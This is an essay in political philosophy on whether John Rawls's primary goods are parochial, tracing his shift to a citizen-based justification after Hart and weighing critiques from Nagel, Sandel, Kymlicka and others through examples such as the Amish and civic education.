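# Are Rawls's primary goods parochial? Liberties, opportunities and self-respect beyond liberal democratic societies

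## What are primary goods, and what would make them parochial?

Primary goods, in the work of the American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002), are the things citizens need whatever their aims in life. He lists five: basic liberties, free movement and choice of occupation, access to offices, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Rawls introduced the list in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised edition 1999), which sets out "justice as fairness", his theory of how a society should arrange its main institutions. He judges whether a society treats its members justly by how its institutions distribute primary goods, not by how happy people are or how worthwhile their ways of life are.

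The worry is that Rawls's list describes what a twentieth-century American liberal would want, and that a monk, a clan elder or the subject of a religious monarchy would rank different things first. The word "parochial" fits this worry, but it covers at least three separate complaints, and answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

### The list and how Rawls drew it up

Rawls first defined primary goods as things that every rational person presumably wants, because they are normally useful whatever that person's plan of life. He later called them all-purpose means and based the list on what people need as citizens rather than on what they want. Health, vigour, intelligence and imagination are useful to anyone too, but Rawls set them aside as natural goods because institutions do not distribute them directly.

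In "The Basic Liberties and Their Priority" (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 1982), Rawls gave a reason for including each primary good on his list. These reasons depend on what he called the two moral powers. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, and the second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what makes a human life worthwhile.

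1. Basic liberties include freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, freedom of association, the right to vote and take part in politics, the integrity of the person and the protections of the rule of law. People need them to develop and use the two moral powers, and to shelter whatever conception of the good they already hold.
2. Free movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of varied opportunities, let people pursue different ends and act on a decision to change them.
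3. The powers of offices and positions of responsibility give room to people's capacities for governing themselves together.
4. Income and wealth help with a very wide range of ends, whatever those happen to be.
5. The social bases of self-respect are the features of institutions that people normally need in order to have a lively sense of their own worth and to pursue their aims with confidence.

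Some entries on Rawls's list are narrower than they sound. The basic liberties include a right to personal property, because people need some material security to be independent and respect themselves. They do not include a right to own factories and natural resources, or a right to share in controlling them under social ownership. Rawls left that choice to each society, in light of its circumstances and traditions, so the list allows both a market economy and a socialist one, which a list copied from American law would not. The entry on self-respect covers institutional facts, such as the public recognition that everyone has equal rights, rather than how citizens feel about themselves.

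Rawls derived the list from an idea of the person, the free and equal citizen who has the two moral powers, by asking what such a person needs, given general facts about human life. He did not ask what people everywhere want, and in the 1982 lecture he doubted that such a survey would find much, since there may be few final ends that people generally share. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), his late restatement of the theory, he also rejected averaging the needs of the religions and philosophies that a society happens to contain. For the liberties, he allowed a historical method as well, which looks at the rights that the more successful democracies protect. Both methods start from democratic materials, because Rawls took his idea of the citizen from the constitutions and political traditions of democratic societies. An opinion poll therefore cannot by itself prove him right or wrong, although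 a finding that many people do not want these goods would weaken the claim that they are useful for nearly any aim.

Rawls also did not regard the list as closed. In response to the question of whether people who surf all day off Malibu count as the least advantaged, he suggested adding leisure time. Leisure is easy to measure, and people can count it as a good without holding a particular religion or philosophy. He was more reluctant to add freedom from physical pain, which is harder for others to check.

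### What the list is for

Rawls used the list in two places. One is the original position, a thought experiment in which representatives, whom he calls the parties, choose principles of justice for a society. Each party acts as trustee for one citizen, but a "veil of ignorance" hides that citizen's class, race, sex, talents and religion, so no party can choose principles to favour their own citizen. He meant the device to work out what follows from convictions about fairness that citizens of a democracy already have, and did not think an imaginary agreement binds anyone.

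A trustee behind the veil knows nothing of the client's aims and so has nothing to bargain for. Rawls solves this by stipulating that the parties prefer more primary goods to fewer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* shows why this stipulation matters by comparing Rawls with the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi imagined a similar choice behind a veil but gave his choosers no definite aims, and he concluded that they would maximise average well-being, which is a form of utilitarianism, the doctrine Rawls hoped to replace. Parties with different aims may well choose different principles, so a bias in the list of primary goods would affect everything built on it.

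Rawls thinks the parties would choose two principles. The first gives each person the same claim to a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties, compatible with the same scheme for everyone. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to offices and positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and only if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. Rawls calls this last condition the difference principle. The first principle has priority over the second, and fair opportunity has priority over the difference principle, so a government may not take away a group's vote even if doing so would speed up growth and make the group richer.

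In Rawls's argument for liberty of conscience, the parties do not know whether the people they represent belong to a majority or a minority faith. Rawls says that a trustee who gambled on a rule favouring the dominant religion, hoping that those people belonged to it, would show that he did not know what a religious conviction was. So the parties insist on equal liberty for every faith.

The other use of the list is in ordinary political life, where citizens need a way to compare their shares that all of them can see and accept. Suppose Amina is a Muslim pharmacist who earns 60,000 a year, Thomas is a Catholic bus driver who earns 40,000, and the law reserves seats in parliament for Christians. Each stands for everyone in the same social position, since Rawls's principles apply to institutions and not to the fortunes of named individuals. Judged by income alone, Amina is better off. But Rawls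 starts with the liberties, and Amina has less than an equal share of them, which even an extra 200,000 a year would not make up for.

Suppose parliament then repeals the rule. The two now have the same liberties, so the next comparison is whether equally able and willing children of drivers and pharmacists have the same prospects of becoming judges or managers. If they do, only income remains to be compared, and the two faiths no longer matter, because Rawls identifies the least advantaged by income and wealth. Thomas's group has the lower income. Whether the gap is just depends on the alternatives. If every workable scheme that narrowed it would leave the drivers with less than 40,000, the gap is just. If some workable scheme would give the lowest group 45,000, the gap is unjust, even if that scheme would reduce the pharmacists' income to 55,000.

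The comparison doesn't require anyone to judge whether the Quran or the catechism is the better guide to life. Thomas may give a tenth of his pay to his parish and feel richer than Amina, but the comparison doesn't take this into account. Rawls took this to be the list's great merit. People who could never agree on how to measure happiness, let alone on the worth of one another's plans, might still agree to compare their situations by things they all normally need.

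### Different faiths and a shared list

Amina's Islam and Thomas's Catholicism are what Rawls calls comprehensive doctrines, which are religious, philosophical or moral views that cover much of life and not only politics. He thought that free institutions will always produce a variety of such doctrines, many of them reasonable, and that only oppression could make a whole society hold the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* notes that he thought oppression would be needed even to unite a society around the liberal philosophies of Kant or Mill.

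Rawls thinks such a society can share principles of justice through an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same political principles for different reasons. Amina might defend liberty of conscience because she believes that God does not want forced worship, Thomas because of his church's teaching on human dignity, and an atheist neighbour because she values independent thought. None of them has to adopt the others' premises. Rawls works out the principles first and only then asks whether the various doctrines can endorse them, so the principles are not a compromise between their views. In a 1998 letter to his editor, printed in the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism* (2005), he wrote that religions based on the authority of a church and a sacred text can support constitutional democracy even though they are not themselves liberal, with fundamentalism as the exception.

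### Three ways to be parochial

A list of goods is parochial in content if it serves some ways of life better than others. The standard sort of example is a monk who has vowed poverty and obedience, so a larger income does little for him and a wide choice of occupations may only distract him. Philosophers raised such counterexamples soon after 1971, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these exposed the need for a better rationale than mere usefulness. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* lists the charge that Rawls's theory is arbitrarily biased towards individualism among the misunderstandings he wished to remove. Rawls also denied that the list has to strike a balance between doctrines. He wrote in 2001 that it has to be fair to free and equal citizens by enabling them to pursue any conception of the good that justice permits. This reply does not end the dispute,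 because a critic can grant that the monk gets the same share as everyone else and still object that the share was designed with other people in mind.

A list is parochial in justification if the reasons for it persuade only people who already hold a particular outlook. For Rawls's list, this charge concerns the idea of the free and equal citizen. In *Justice as Fairness: Political Not Metaphysical*, Rawls (1985) acknowledged that this idea belongs to one political tradition, in which citizens regard themselves as sources of valid claims in their own right. He contrasted them with members of a society in which claims carry weight only if they derive from a person's duties to society or assigned role. Someone raised with the second view might understand Rawls's whole case for equal liberties but find its first premise foreign.

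A list is parochial in scope if it properly applies only to some societies. Rawls raised this possibility himself. In the same 1985 essay, he said that he had framed justice as fairness for a modern constitutional democracy, and that whether it extends to societies with other histories was a separate question he would not prejudge. Two years later, he opened *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* by remarking that the aims of political philosophy depend on the society it addresses. Even the priority of the liberties holds only under reasonably favourable conditions, where a society's culture, its skill in running institutions and its level of wealth (which need not be high) make it possible to establish the liberties and exercise them fully.

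The fact that an American professor drew up the list is a reason to check it for bias, but it does not establish any of these charges. Protection against arbitrary arrest may have reached Rawls through European and American bills of rights, but it also benefits a villager who has never heard of a bill of rights.

These charges can also apply separately. For example, liberty of conscience can serve nearly everyone even if some of the reasons given for it persuade only a few. Rawls gives several arguments for it. In one, he treats people's convictions as fixed and non-negotiable, and points out that any of them might turn out to be a minority's. A devout believer can readily accept this argument. Two others rest on people's capacity to examine and revise their conception of the good. These may not persuade a believer who regards her faith as a received truth rather than a plan she might revise,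 but she still has the same interest in not being imprisoned for praying.

Conversely, people can accept the reasons for a list whose content favours others. The monks might agree that it is sensible for a state to count income, because anyone can check it and no religious endorsement is needed, yet still benefit less from the money than their neighbours do.

Which societies the list of primary goods applies to is a further question. A country without working courts may be unable to secure the basic liberties for now, even though its people would benefit from them and find the arguments for them convincing. A liberal could also insist that every society owes its members the full list while admitting that it suits some lives better than others.

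The charges about justification and scope are connected in practice. The more the case for primary goods rests on ideas from democratic culture, the harder it is to tell a society without that culture that it must adopt the list. But to get from the charge about justification to the one about scope, Rawls would need the further premise that principles bind a society only if its members could come to accept the reasons for them, starting from their current views. Someone who rejects that premise can concede that the argument for equal liberty began in Europe and North America and still hold that Kazanistan, the Muslim people Rawls later imagined as a decent but nonliberal society, wrongs its religious minorities by closing its highest offices to them.

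## Did Rawls himself come to base primary goods on liberal citizenship?

Yes. In 1971 Rawls defined primary goods as things every rational person would want. By the early 1980s he defined them as things people need in order to live as free and equal citizens, and he kept that definition. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart did much to prompt the change. In 1973 he objected that a rational person's interests could not explain why liberty should always come before money. Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, answered that this ranking rests on a conception of the person "that would be recognized as liberal". This answers Hart's objection, but it bases the argument on an idea that people outside liberal democracies may not share.

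### What every rational person wants

In the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defined primary goods without mentioning citizens. He started from an account of goodness that he traced to Aristotle and thought utilitarians also accepted. On this account, a person's good depends on the long-term plan of life that is most rational for her, given reasonably favourable circumstances. Plans differ with people's abilities, circumstances and wants, but Rawls assumed that every plan needs liberty, opportunity and money. He added this account of goodness after the philosopher Allan Gibbard criticised the veil of ignorance in an early draft.

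A merchant under an absolute monarch has a plan of life, as a voter does, so Rawls's definition of primary goods seems to cover both. Yet in the preface to *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls offered his theory as the most appropriate moral basis for a democratic society. He did not explain how a seemingly universal definition fitted into a theory meant for democracies.

The gap matters most for the priority of liberty. If liberty and money are both useful for any plan, a rational person wants both, but that doesn't mean she should refuse to trade one for the other. In 1971 Rawls accepted that such trades could make sense in a poor society. His "general conception" of justice, which he reserved for such societies, allows people to give up some political rights if everyone gains enough in return.

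Rawls argued that once a society reaches a certain level of wealth, it would be irrational for anyone behind the veil of ignorance to accept less liberty in exchange for more income. He reasoned that people satisfy their most urgent material wants first, so each further gain in income matters less to them. As their society grows richer, they also become better able to use their liberties, and they care more about pursuing religious and cultural interests and having some control over the laws they live under.

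### Hart's objection

Rawls claimed to argue from interests that any self-interested rational person has. But Hart suspected that Rawls had tacitly given the parties his own ideal of a public-spirited citizen, who values political activity and service to others too highly to exchange them for comfort. Someone with that ideal has a reason to put liberty first, but a person can be perfectly rational without it.

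An extra 1,000 a year may matter less to a farmer who rarely votes once his roof is sound and his barn is full, but it still matters, and an extra 20,000 might well be worth more to him than his vote. Diminishing returns to income make giving up the vote for money less attractive but do not rule it out, whereas Rawls's priority rule forbids the exchange however large the gain. Rawls later called his 1971 appeal to diminishing marginal benefits an error, saying that it does not fit with the fixed hierarchy of interests that the priority of liberty needs.

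Hart found a second gap, in how Rawls dealt with conflicts between liberties. In 1971 Rawls seemed to say that a society should settle them by choosing the most extensive system of liberty. Hart replied that this works only in the simplest cases. A rule that people must speak one at a time limits what each person may do but makes discussion possible, and adding up quantities of freedom does not show whether the rule is good.

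### From the two moral powers to the liberties

In the 1981 lecture, which he expanded for print the following year, Rawls conceded that he had not given sufficient grounds for the priority of liberty. He agreed with Hart that an idea of the person lay behind it, but denied that the idea was Hart's public-spirited citizen. He said that devotion to politics is one conception of the good among many, and that most people in a large modern state will give it a smaller place in their lives than other things.

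He instead put forward the idea of someone with the two moral powers. Anyone who has these powers to the minimum degree needed for lifelong social cooperation counts as a full and equal member of society. Differences in talent above that minimum may affect who gets a particular job, but not anyone's standing as a citizen.

The parties in the original position are still trustees who care only about their clients' good, and they do not hold this idea as an ideal. Rawls built it into the conditions under which they choose. They stand in equal positions, the veil hides their clients' place in society, and they know that their clients have the two powers and need whatever it takes to develop and use them. The result therefore depends on a liberal idea of the person, even though no party argues from it.

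Rawls then linked the liberties to two uses of the powers, which he called the "two fundamental cases". In one, citizens use their sense of justice to judge their society's main institutions and policies. In the other, they use their reason to guide their lives as a whole.

**Political liberties and freedom of thought** allow people to judge institutions. People cannot apply principles of justice to their government if they have no vote, if opposition is a crime, or if censors decide what they may read. Rawls concluded that these liberties require some form of representative democracy, with a free press, free political speech and freedom of assembly.

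A trustee has to see how this serves the client, because trustees may not value a sense of justice for its own sake. Rawls gave three reasons why it does. The first is stability. Everyone's plans go better where people can rely on one another to be fair without severe and costly punishments, and Rawls thought a public guarantee of equal liberties does most to produce that reliance. Second, equal liberties support self-respect. Third, people gain when others develop talents that they have not developed themselves. In his example, each member of an orchestra could have learned any instrument but had time to master only one, and together they achieve what none could alone.

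**Liberty of conscience and freedom of association** are needed for guiding one's own life. The trustee who refuses to gamble with a client's faith already has one reason to insist on liberty of conscience, but that reason treats the faith as settled. Rawls drew two more from the power to form and revise a conception of the good. First, nobody can be sure that her way of life contains no mistakes, so she needs the freedom to examine it and to get things wrong. Second, some people want to understand why their beliefs are true and to make them their own, an idea Rawls took from John Stuart Mill. Such a person may still affirm the tradition she grew up in, and Rawls added that those who simply take their beliefs on faith deserve no criticism for it. Freedom of association comes with liberty of conscience because a believer who may not meet fellow believers cannot practise most religions.

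The integrity of the person and the rule of law support other liberties. People who can be enslaved, or jailed without trial, cannot safely vote, publish or change religion.

This derivation also let Rawls answer Hart's point about conflicts. He dropped "most extensive" from his first principle and required "a fully adequate scheme" of liberties instead. A liberty's weight now depends on how much it contributes to the two uses of the moral powers. Advocacy of revolution therefore gets full protection unless it incites imminent violence. Libel of a private person is not protected, because it does nothing to help citizens judge their institutions. For a similar reason, governments may regulate advertisements for consumer goods.

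The farmer may still care more about 20,000 a year than about his vote, but his trustee now represents him as a citizen whose highest interests lie in developing and using the two moral powers. Income helps him pursue his aims within that status, so the trustee will not give up part of the status for more income. The priority of liberty makes sense once we describe the farmer this way. Hart's objection has force only against an argument that describes the farmer simply as a rational man with wants.

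### How much of the list comes from democratic experience

Rawls derived the basic liberties from the two moral powers, but he also allowed a historical method, which identifies them by surveying democratic constitutions that have worked well. The parties behind the veil know nothing of this history. Rawls pointed out, however, that the people who set up the thought experiment do know it, and that it may influence the principles they present to the parties.

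Rawls expected the list to improve in stages. Philosophers start with one list and look for another that the parties would prefer, stopping when they can no longer decide between the lists on reflection. Constitution-makers, legislators and judges then fill in the details for their own society.

The competing principles also come from a particular tradition, the history of moral and political philosophy as Rawls knew it. He had the parties compare his two principles with utilitarianism, perfectionism (the view that institutions should promote human excellence) and intuitionism (the view that we weigh several principles case by case, without a fixed ranking). He said his aim was to show that his principles give a better account of freedom and equality in a democratic society than these rivals, and that he did not need to show they would win against every possible alternative. The parties never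 consider, for instance, a principle that gives people a political voice according to their religious community or hereditary office. A defender of that principle could accept every step of Rawls's comparison and point out that it left out her view.

Rawls gave liberty priority only under "reasonably favorable conditions", and it is not entirely clear what these include. He took it as evident that the United States met them. He counted a society's culture among the conditions, but treated the political will to secure the liberties as a separate question. Suppose a country has good courts and moderate wealth, but most of its people reject equal citizenship. If that rejection is a lack of political will, the priority of liberty still applies and the country is failing to honour it, but if it is part of the culture that makes conditions unfavourable, the priority does not yet apply. Rawls did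 not say which, and had little need to because he was writing for a democracy.

### The later texts

In 1985 Rawls said he had changed his account of primary goods in three lectures published in 1980. The new account, he said, clearly depended on a particular conception of persons and their higher-order interests, so it was not a purely psychological, sociological or historical claim.

In *Justice as Fairness: Political Not Metaphysical*, Rawls also returned to a point from the 1971 book, that a valid argument from true premises is not enough for a justification. We offer justifications to people who disagree with us, so we have to begin from premises both sides publicly accept. In a democracy, he found this common ground in convictions such as the belief in religious toleration and the rejection of slavery, and in the ideas behind the country's institutions. He presented his conception of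 justice as a possible basis for willing agreement among citizens, not as a true conception, because he thought that no state since the Reformation had been able to secure public agreement on basic questions of philosophy without violating basic liberties.

In his 1981 reply to Hart, Rawls had said that his premise was liberal. Now he also explained why he did not mean to prove it to everyone. The explanation helps only where people already accept the premise in some form. Rawls left open whether the theory could extend to other kinds of society.

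Rawls reprinted the 1981 lecture as a chapter of *Political Liberalism* (1993), his book on how citizens with conflicting religions and philosophies can share principles of justice. His derivation of primary goods from the two moral powers thus became part of a theory for societies that are deeply divided about the good but share democratic institutions.

Rawls explained the original fault most plainly in the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, which he wrote in 1990 and published in 1999. The 1971 text, he said, had left it unclear whether something is a primary good solely because of the natural facts of human psychology, or also because of a moral conception of the person that embodies a certain ideal. He now chose the second answer. So Hart was right that the theory relied partly on an ideal, although he had identified the wrong one. Rawls had started to correct the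 text in 1975 for the German translation, but the corrected version did not appear in English for another 24 years, and much of the criticism of his theory is aimed at the original wording.

In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), Rawls wrote even more bluntly that primary goods are what people need as citizens, and not merely as human beings described without any normative idea.

Rawls also wrote that people left to their own reflections would most likely never come to think of themselves as free and equal, let alone want to live by that idea. They learn it by growing up under institutions that express it and by taking part in public life. If that is right, we should not expect people raised under very different institutions to hold the idea, and we cannot conclude that they have reasoned badly if they don't.

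### What remains for someone who does not see herself as a free and equal citizen

Suppose Ana lives under a hereditary king in a country with honest courts and a decent standard of living. She thinks what people may claim from society depends on the duties of their station. She has heard the case for equal citizenship and finds it strange. What can Rawls say to her?

Rawls can still tell Ana that the goods on his list are useful, since his revisions did not withdraw that claim. She may well agree that money, safety from arbitrary arrest and the freedom to practise her religion all help her to live as she wishes. But their usefulness gives her no reason to think that everyone should have these liberties equally, or that nothing else may outweigh them. If the king offers to build clinics in every village in exchange for closing the elected council, she may think it a good bargain. Hart's objection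 applies to her in full, because she rejects the idea of the person that Rawls used to answer it.

The argument about not gambling with people's faith looks more promising because it does not ask Ana to regard her religion as something she might revise. But it asks her to reason as if she did not know which religion she belonged to. If she belongs to the established church, she knows she is in the majority. Rawls denies the parties this knowledge because citizens are equals and nobody should be able to shape the rules to suit their own group. Ana does not accept that premise. A member of a minority faith in the same country has an obvious interest in toleration, but only for her own group.

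Rawls's 1971 answer for feudal and caste societies did not depend on democratic culture. People in such societies accept their rank, he argued, because they believe it belongs to a fixed natural or divine order. The parties in the original position know that institutions change and that human beings can shape them, and a just society may not keep the peace by spreading false beliefs. This would be a good reply to Ana if she thought the monarchy was a fact of nature, but she may know that people created it and could abolish it, and still think it the best arrangement they have found. Rawls also assumed without argument that belief in a fixed order is false. Where that belief is religious, his reply is hard to combine with his later policy of leaving disputed religious questions alone.

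In the 1981 lecture, Rawls wrote that we reach an impasse with someone who denies that liberty of conscience is basic and holds that every human interest can be exchanged for others at some rate. He suggested that one way to continue was to show that the basic liberties form a coherent and workable scheme that fits the deepest convictions of a democratic regime. Ana does not share those convictions, so she would learn something about democracies from this but would not gain a reason to want one.

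Ana and Rawls may disagree about less than it seems, though. The two moral powers themselves are not especially democratic. Ana can easily grant that a shepherd can keep fair agreements and have a view of what makes life worthwhile. She may doubt the power to revise that view, if she thinks that abandoning one's faith is a failure rather than an exercise of reason. But her main disagreement is with the claim that having these powers is enough to make someone a full and equal member of society. In the lecture, Rawls introduced that claim as a step in setting out his conception of the person and gave no argument for it meant for outsiders.

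Such an argument may be possible. One might say that anyone who can understand the terms of social cooperation, and is expected to obey them, is owed an equal say in setting them. Ana could consider this without first becoming a democrat. But it is a moral claim about people everywhere, and from 1985 Rawls tried to avoid resting his theory on claims to universal truth. Philosophers who want to persuade Ana can use the argument, but they will have to defend it as true, which Rawls was unwilling to do.

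Rawls's position is stronger if Ana moves to a democracy and joins a strict religious community there. He did not require citizens to think of themselves as free and equal in their personal or religious lives. The state will not object if Ana believes she has no right to question her church's authority, but it will not enforce her submission, so she remains legally free to leave. She can also support this arrangement for her own reasons, for example because she thinks forced obedience has no religious value.

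Rawls lost less by revising his argument than it might appear. He addressed the 1971 argument to every rational person, including Ana, but if Hart was right, it never gave her a good reason to put liberty first. The revised argument works only for people who accept its starting point, so Rawls had no argument for the priority of liberty to offer societies whose members reject equal citizenship. When he turned to such societies in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he did not ask their members to choose principles for their own institutions from behind a veil of ignorance.

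## Do primary goods favour individualist lives even within a liberal society?

Primary goods do favour individualist lives to some extent, though less than Rawls's first critics thought. Members of a close religious community can use their liberties and incomes to live together as their faith requires. But the same goods make it easier for their children to leave, and a person who mainly wants to be left alone has no comparable worry.

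The Old Order Amish illustrate the problem. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972; text from Teaching American History), the US Supreme Court describes their belief that salvation requires life in a church community apart from the world. They play down material success and reject competition. Amish parents in Wisconsin sent their children to school through the eighth grade but refused to keep them there until 16, as state law required. Expert witnesses testified about how compulsory high school could affect the survival of Amish communities, and the Court sided with the parents. In the fifth lecture of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls discusses religious groups that want to live apart from modern culture.

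Some primary goods clearly serve the Amish. Liberty of conscience matters a great deal to a small church whose founders rejected the established ones. But a wide choice of occupations is less welcome to parents who hope their son will farm near his church and never seriously consider other work.

### The critics' case

Thomas Nagel made the best-known version of the charge in "Rawls on Justice", his 1973 review of *A Theory of Justice*. He argued that the veil of ignorance does not treat all conceptions of the good equally, even though it hides them all from the parties, because the parties still choose by looking at primary goods, which are more useful for some ways of life than for others. Primary goods are more useful to people who need room to pursue their own plans than to people who believe that they can live well only in a particular kind of society.

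Suppose a novelist and an Amish farmer have the same liberties and each earn 50,000 a year. The novelist can buy books and time to write, and needs little from her neighbours. The farmer needs neighbours who share his faith, help to build his barn and bring up children who will do the same, and he cannot buy such neighbours at any income. In *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, Adrian Piper concludes from Nagel's argument that once the veil of ignorance lifts, people may find they have committed themselves to institutions that violate their deepest convictions.

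On Nagel's account, primary goods may benefit the farmer less than the novelist. Adina Schwartz argued in "Moral Neutrality and Primary Goods" (1973) that a preference for more of them can do harm. Rawls had said in 1971 that the parties risk nothing by asking for a larger share, since nobody has to accept more than she wants. Schwartz imagined a socialist who objects to living in a society built on the preference for more wealth. The socialist can give her own money away, but she will still live among people who organise their lives around getting more. Likewise, an Amish farmer who refuses a larger income cannot stop land prices from rising around him or a factory from offering his sons higher wages.

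Rawls has a partial answer to Schwartz. He did not think that justice requires endless economic growth, and his principles allow a socialist economy. But if two workable schemes are equally good for liberty and opportunity, the difference principle favours the one that gives the worst-off group a higher income, even if many people would prefer a poorer and less commercial society.

Michael Teitelman had already objected, in "The Limits of Individualism" (1972), to the individualism of Rawls's starting point, where the parties take no interest in one another's aims. This complaint is easier to answer, because the citizens whom the parties represent may still care most about their families and churches.

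The American philosopher Michael Sandel took the criticism further in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982). In 1971 Rawls had linked the priority of justice over particular views of the good to a broadly Kantian idea that people choose their own ends. Sandel replied that some attachments are part of who a person is. On this view, an Amish woman's faith is part of her identity in a way that a preference for quilting over baking is not, and a party in the original position who knows nothing of such attachments cannot speak for her.

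Rawls later said that the original position is a way of reasoning about institutions and implies no theory of the self. Piper makes a related point, arguing that the earlier critics, including Nagel and Schwartz, treat the parties as real people who go on to live in the society they chose, with memories and regrets. Rawls's trustees are not such people, but Nagel's objection applies equally to the farmer whom a trustee represents, and who has to live with the result.

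The case against the list doesn't depend on Sandel's view of the self either. *Guidelines for a Pluralist Society* (Francis, 2009) cites the political theorist Amy Gutmann's phrase "the tyranny of dualisms" for the assumption that people either choose all their ends freely or receive them all from their community. An Amish teenager may fit neither description, finding another life very hard to imagine but still being able to leave.

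### Rawls's reply

Rawls answered these critics in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) and later worked part of his answer into *Political Liberalism*. He pointed out that people can use primary goods together even though each person has a separate share. The Amish can form churches, buy neighbouring farms and pool their money to pay one another's hospital bills. Freedom of association protects all of this, so people need not be selfish or acquisitive to have reason to want the goods on the list.

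Rawls thought that any set of institutions encourages some ways of life and discourages others, and he did not claim that primary goods help them all equally. Some of the discouraged ways of life conflict with justice itself, such as those that depend on owning slaves. Others are permissible but attract too few followers to survive under free institutions. Rawls borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea that there is "no social world without loss", and he said it was too optimistic to think that only unworthy ways of life die out in a just society.

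Rawls also said that a bias would be unjust only if individualistic lives alone could last in a liberal society, or if they predominated so much that religious and communal associations could not flourish. The conditions that led to this would also have to be unjust. The Amish are evidence that communal lives can last, since there are several times as many of them in the United States now as in 1972, although the Court's exemption may have helped.

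The requirement that the conditions be unjust is more controversial. Suppose Amish communities collapsed because farmland became too expensive and factories hired their young people. If this happened under institutions that satisfied Rawls's two principles, he would regret it but would not call it unjust. A critic who thinks those principles favour the novelist will not accept them as the test of whether the farmer was treated fairly. Rawls anticipated this objection and replied that we can tell how much room a way of life should get only by appeal to a reasonable conception of justice, so the question is which conception is the most reasonable. His answer rests on the idea of the free and equal citizen. The dispute about whether the list's content is parochial therefore becomes a dispute about how the list is justified.

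Rawls also denied that people should get extra resources if their way of life costs more. Some believers have a duty to go on pilgrimages or build magnificent temples, while others need only a room to pray in. Rawls thought that if the state funded each group according to its religious needs, it would cause bitter religious conflict. He expected people to adjust their aims to the share they could reasonably count on. This is hard on the Amish if land prices double, but it is just as hard on a solitary collector of rare violins if violin prices double, so it is not biased against communal life in particular.

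### What the children must learn

Schooling is a harder case for Rawls because both parents and children have claims. Amish parents have liberty of conscience and freedom of association. Their children will also have these liberties, along with a free choice of occupation, but can make little use of them without knowing they have them.

Rawls wanted the state to require that children learn their constitutional and civic rights, including that leaving their religion is not a crime. He did not want them to remain members simply out of ignorance of their rights or fear of punishment. He also wanted their education to prepare them to support themselves and encourage them to deal fairly with the rest of society. He contrasted this with the liberalism of Kant or Mill, which might lead a state to teach children to value autonomy and individuality throughout their lives. Edenberg's *Civic Education*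 describes the civic education of children as a central test of how far Rawls's political liberalism differs from these broader kinds.

A teacher could explain the law on leaving a religion in an afternoon, but it is less clear what children need in order to support themselves. A 16-year-old who has learned to farm may be able to earn a living among the Amish but struggle elsewhere. The Revealer's *Hasidic Yeshivas and Children's Rights* describes a similar problem among Hasidic Jews in New York, where boys receive little secular education. Shulem Deen, who later left his community, watched a friend fail a programming course because of his poor English, and wondered whether his own children would be unable to leave the roles they grew up in. Rawls did not say whether children must be able to earn a living outside their community or only inside it, and the state can demand much more English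 and mathematics if they must be able to earn one outside.

Rawls acknowledged that some children who learn about their rights will go on to adopt a more thoroughly liberal outlook, and he thought society may have to accept this, often with regret. But this burdens some families more than others. A secular family in Chicago loses nothing when its children learn that they may leave a church, and no law requires those children to learn enough about farming and worship to join the Amish.

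Rawls's best defence is that the rights belong to the child. If parents' religious liberty allowed them to keep a daughter from learning that she may leave, she would have liberty of conscience in name only. But he gave little guidance on how to weigh her future opportunities against her parents' liberty. Brennan and Noggle (1999), in *Rawls's Neglected Childhood*, observe that *A Theory of Justice* has several chapters on how children develop moral reasoning but almost nothing on their moral status. In the Wisconsin case, Justice William Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children had testified about her wishes.

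*Moral Education in the Liberal State* argues that political liberals should let reasonable citizens choose the worldview in which state-sponsored schools educate their children, which offers parents more than Rawls did. The Amish could then avoid schools that present their faith as one option among many, but the proposal would not settle how much mathematics a child needs.

### Should the list include culture?

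In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished three versions of the charge that the liberal state favours individualistic ways of life, and argued that each misinterprets liberal theory. But he thought they raised important questions about culture that liberals had ignored. In *Liberalism, Community and Culture*, published the same year, he proposed extending Rawls's list, arguing that membership of a culture is itself a primary good.

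In *Political Liberalism, Cultural Membership, and the Family*, Mallon (1999) sets out the argument that people need a culture to exercise one of Rawls's two moral powers, forming and revising a conception of the good. They choose among roles that their culture offers, such as farmer, nun or doctor, and learn what these roles mean through its language and history. Someone without a secure culture is therefore worse placed to decide how to live, whatever she would have decided.

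Callan (2016) explains why the omission matters. Kymlicka thought that liberal philosophers treat a secure cultural setting as a primary good without acknowledging it, and that this is bad for minorities. English-speaking Canadians find their language in schools, courts and shops without asking for it, while an Inuit community may have to campaign for the same thing. Kymlicka wanted to protect threatened cultures by giving their members special rights, which he thought could sometimes temporarily override certain basic liberties.

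Not everyone thinks this requires a new entry on the list. *Cultural Success* discusses Samuel Scheffler's (2007) objection that the ordinary liberal freedoms already let people adapt their cultures to changing circumstances. That is plausible for the Amish, who run their own churches and farms, but less convincing for a people whose children cannot use their own language in any school or workplace, because freedom of speech does not supply teachers or employers who understand them.

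Mallon uses the proposal to solve a different problem in Rawls. Parents give their children very unequal starts, so fair equality of opportunity seems to require the state to abolish families and bring up all children itself. Rawls admitted in 1971 that the idea of equal opportunity, taken alone, tends to support this conclusion. Mallon defends the family by arguing that children need a culture, and that people can pass one on only by teaching its ideals as mostly true. Families can teach this way, but a state that has to justify itself to citizens of many faiths is not allowed to. He does not rely on the argument that children need a family's love to develop morally, because he thinks well-funded state care could provide enough.

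Mallon concludes that cultural membership takes priority over equal opportunity. He imagines a child from a community that avoids technology who later wants to be a computer animator. She will be far behind the children of animators in Silicon Valley, and the state cannot remove this disadvantage without removing the differences between the two cultures. Mallon holds that a child has a right to acquire a culture within her family, and that the state may not interfere with this to equalise opportunities.

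This argument would help the Amish only to a limited extent, because Mallon says that "a context of choice" needs protection, not any particular culture. If every Amish child grew up in an ordinary suburban family, each would still have a culture and so would not lack the good that Mallon wants to add to the list.

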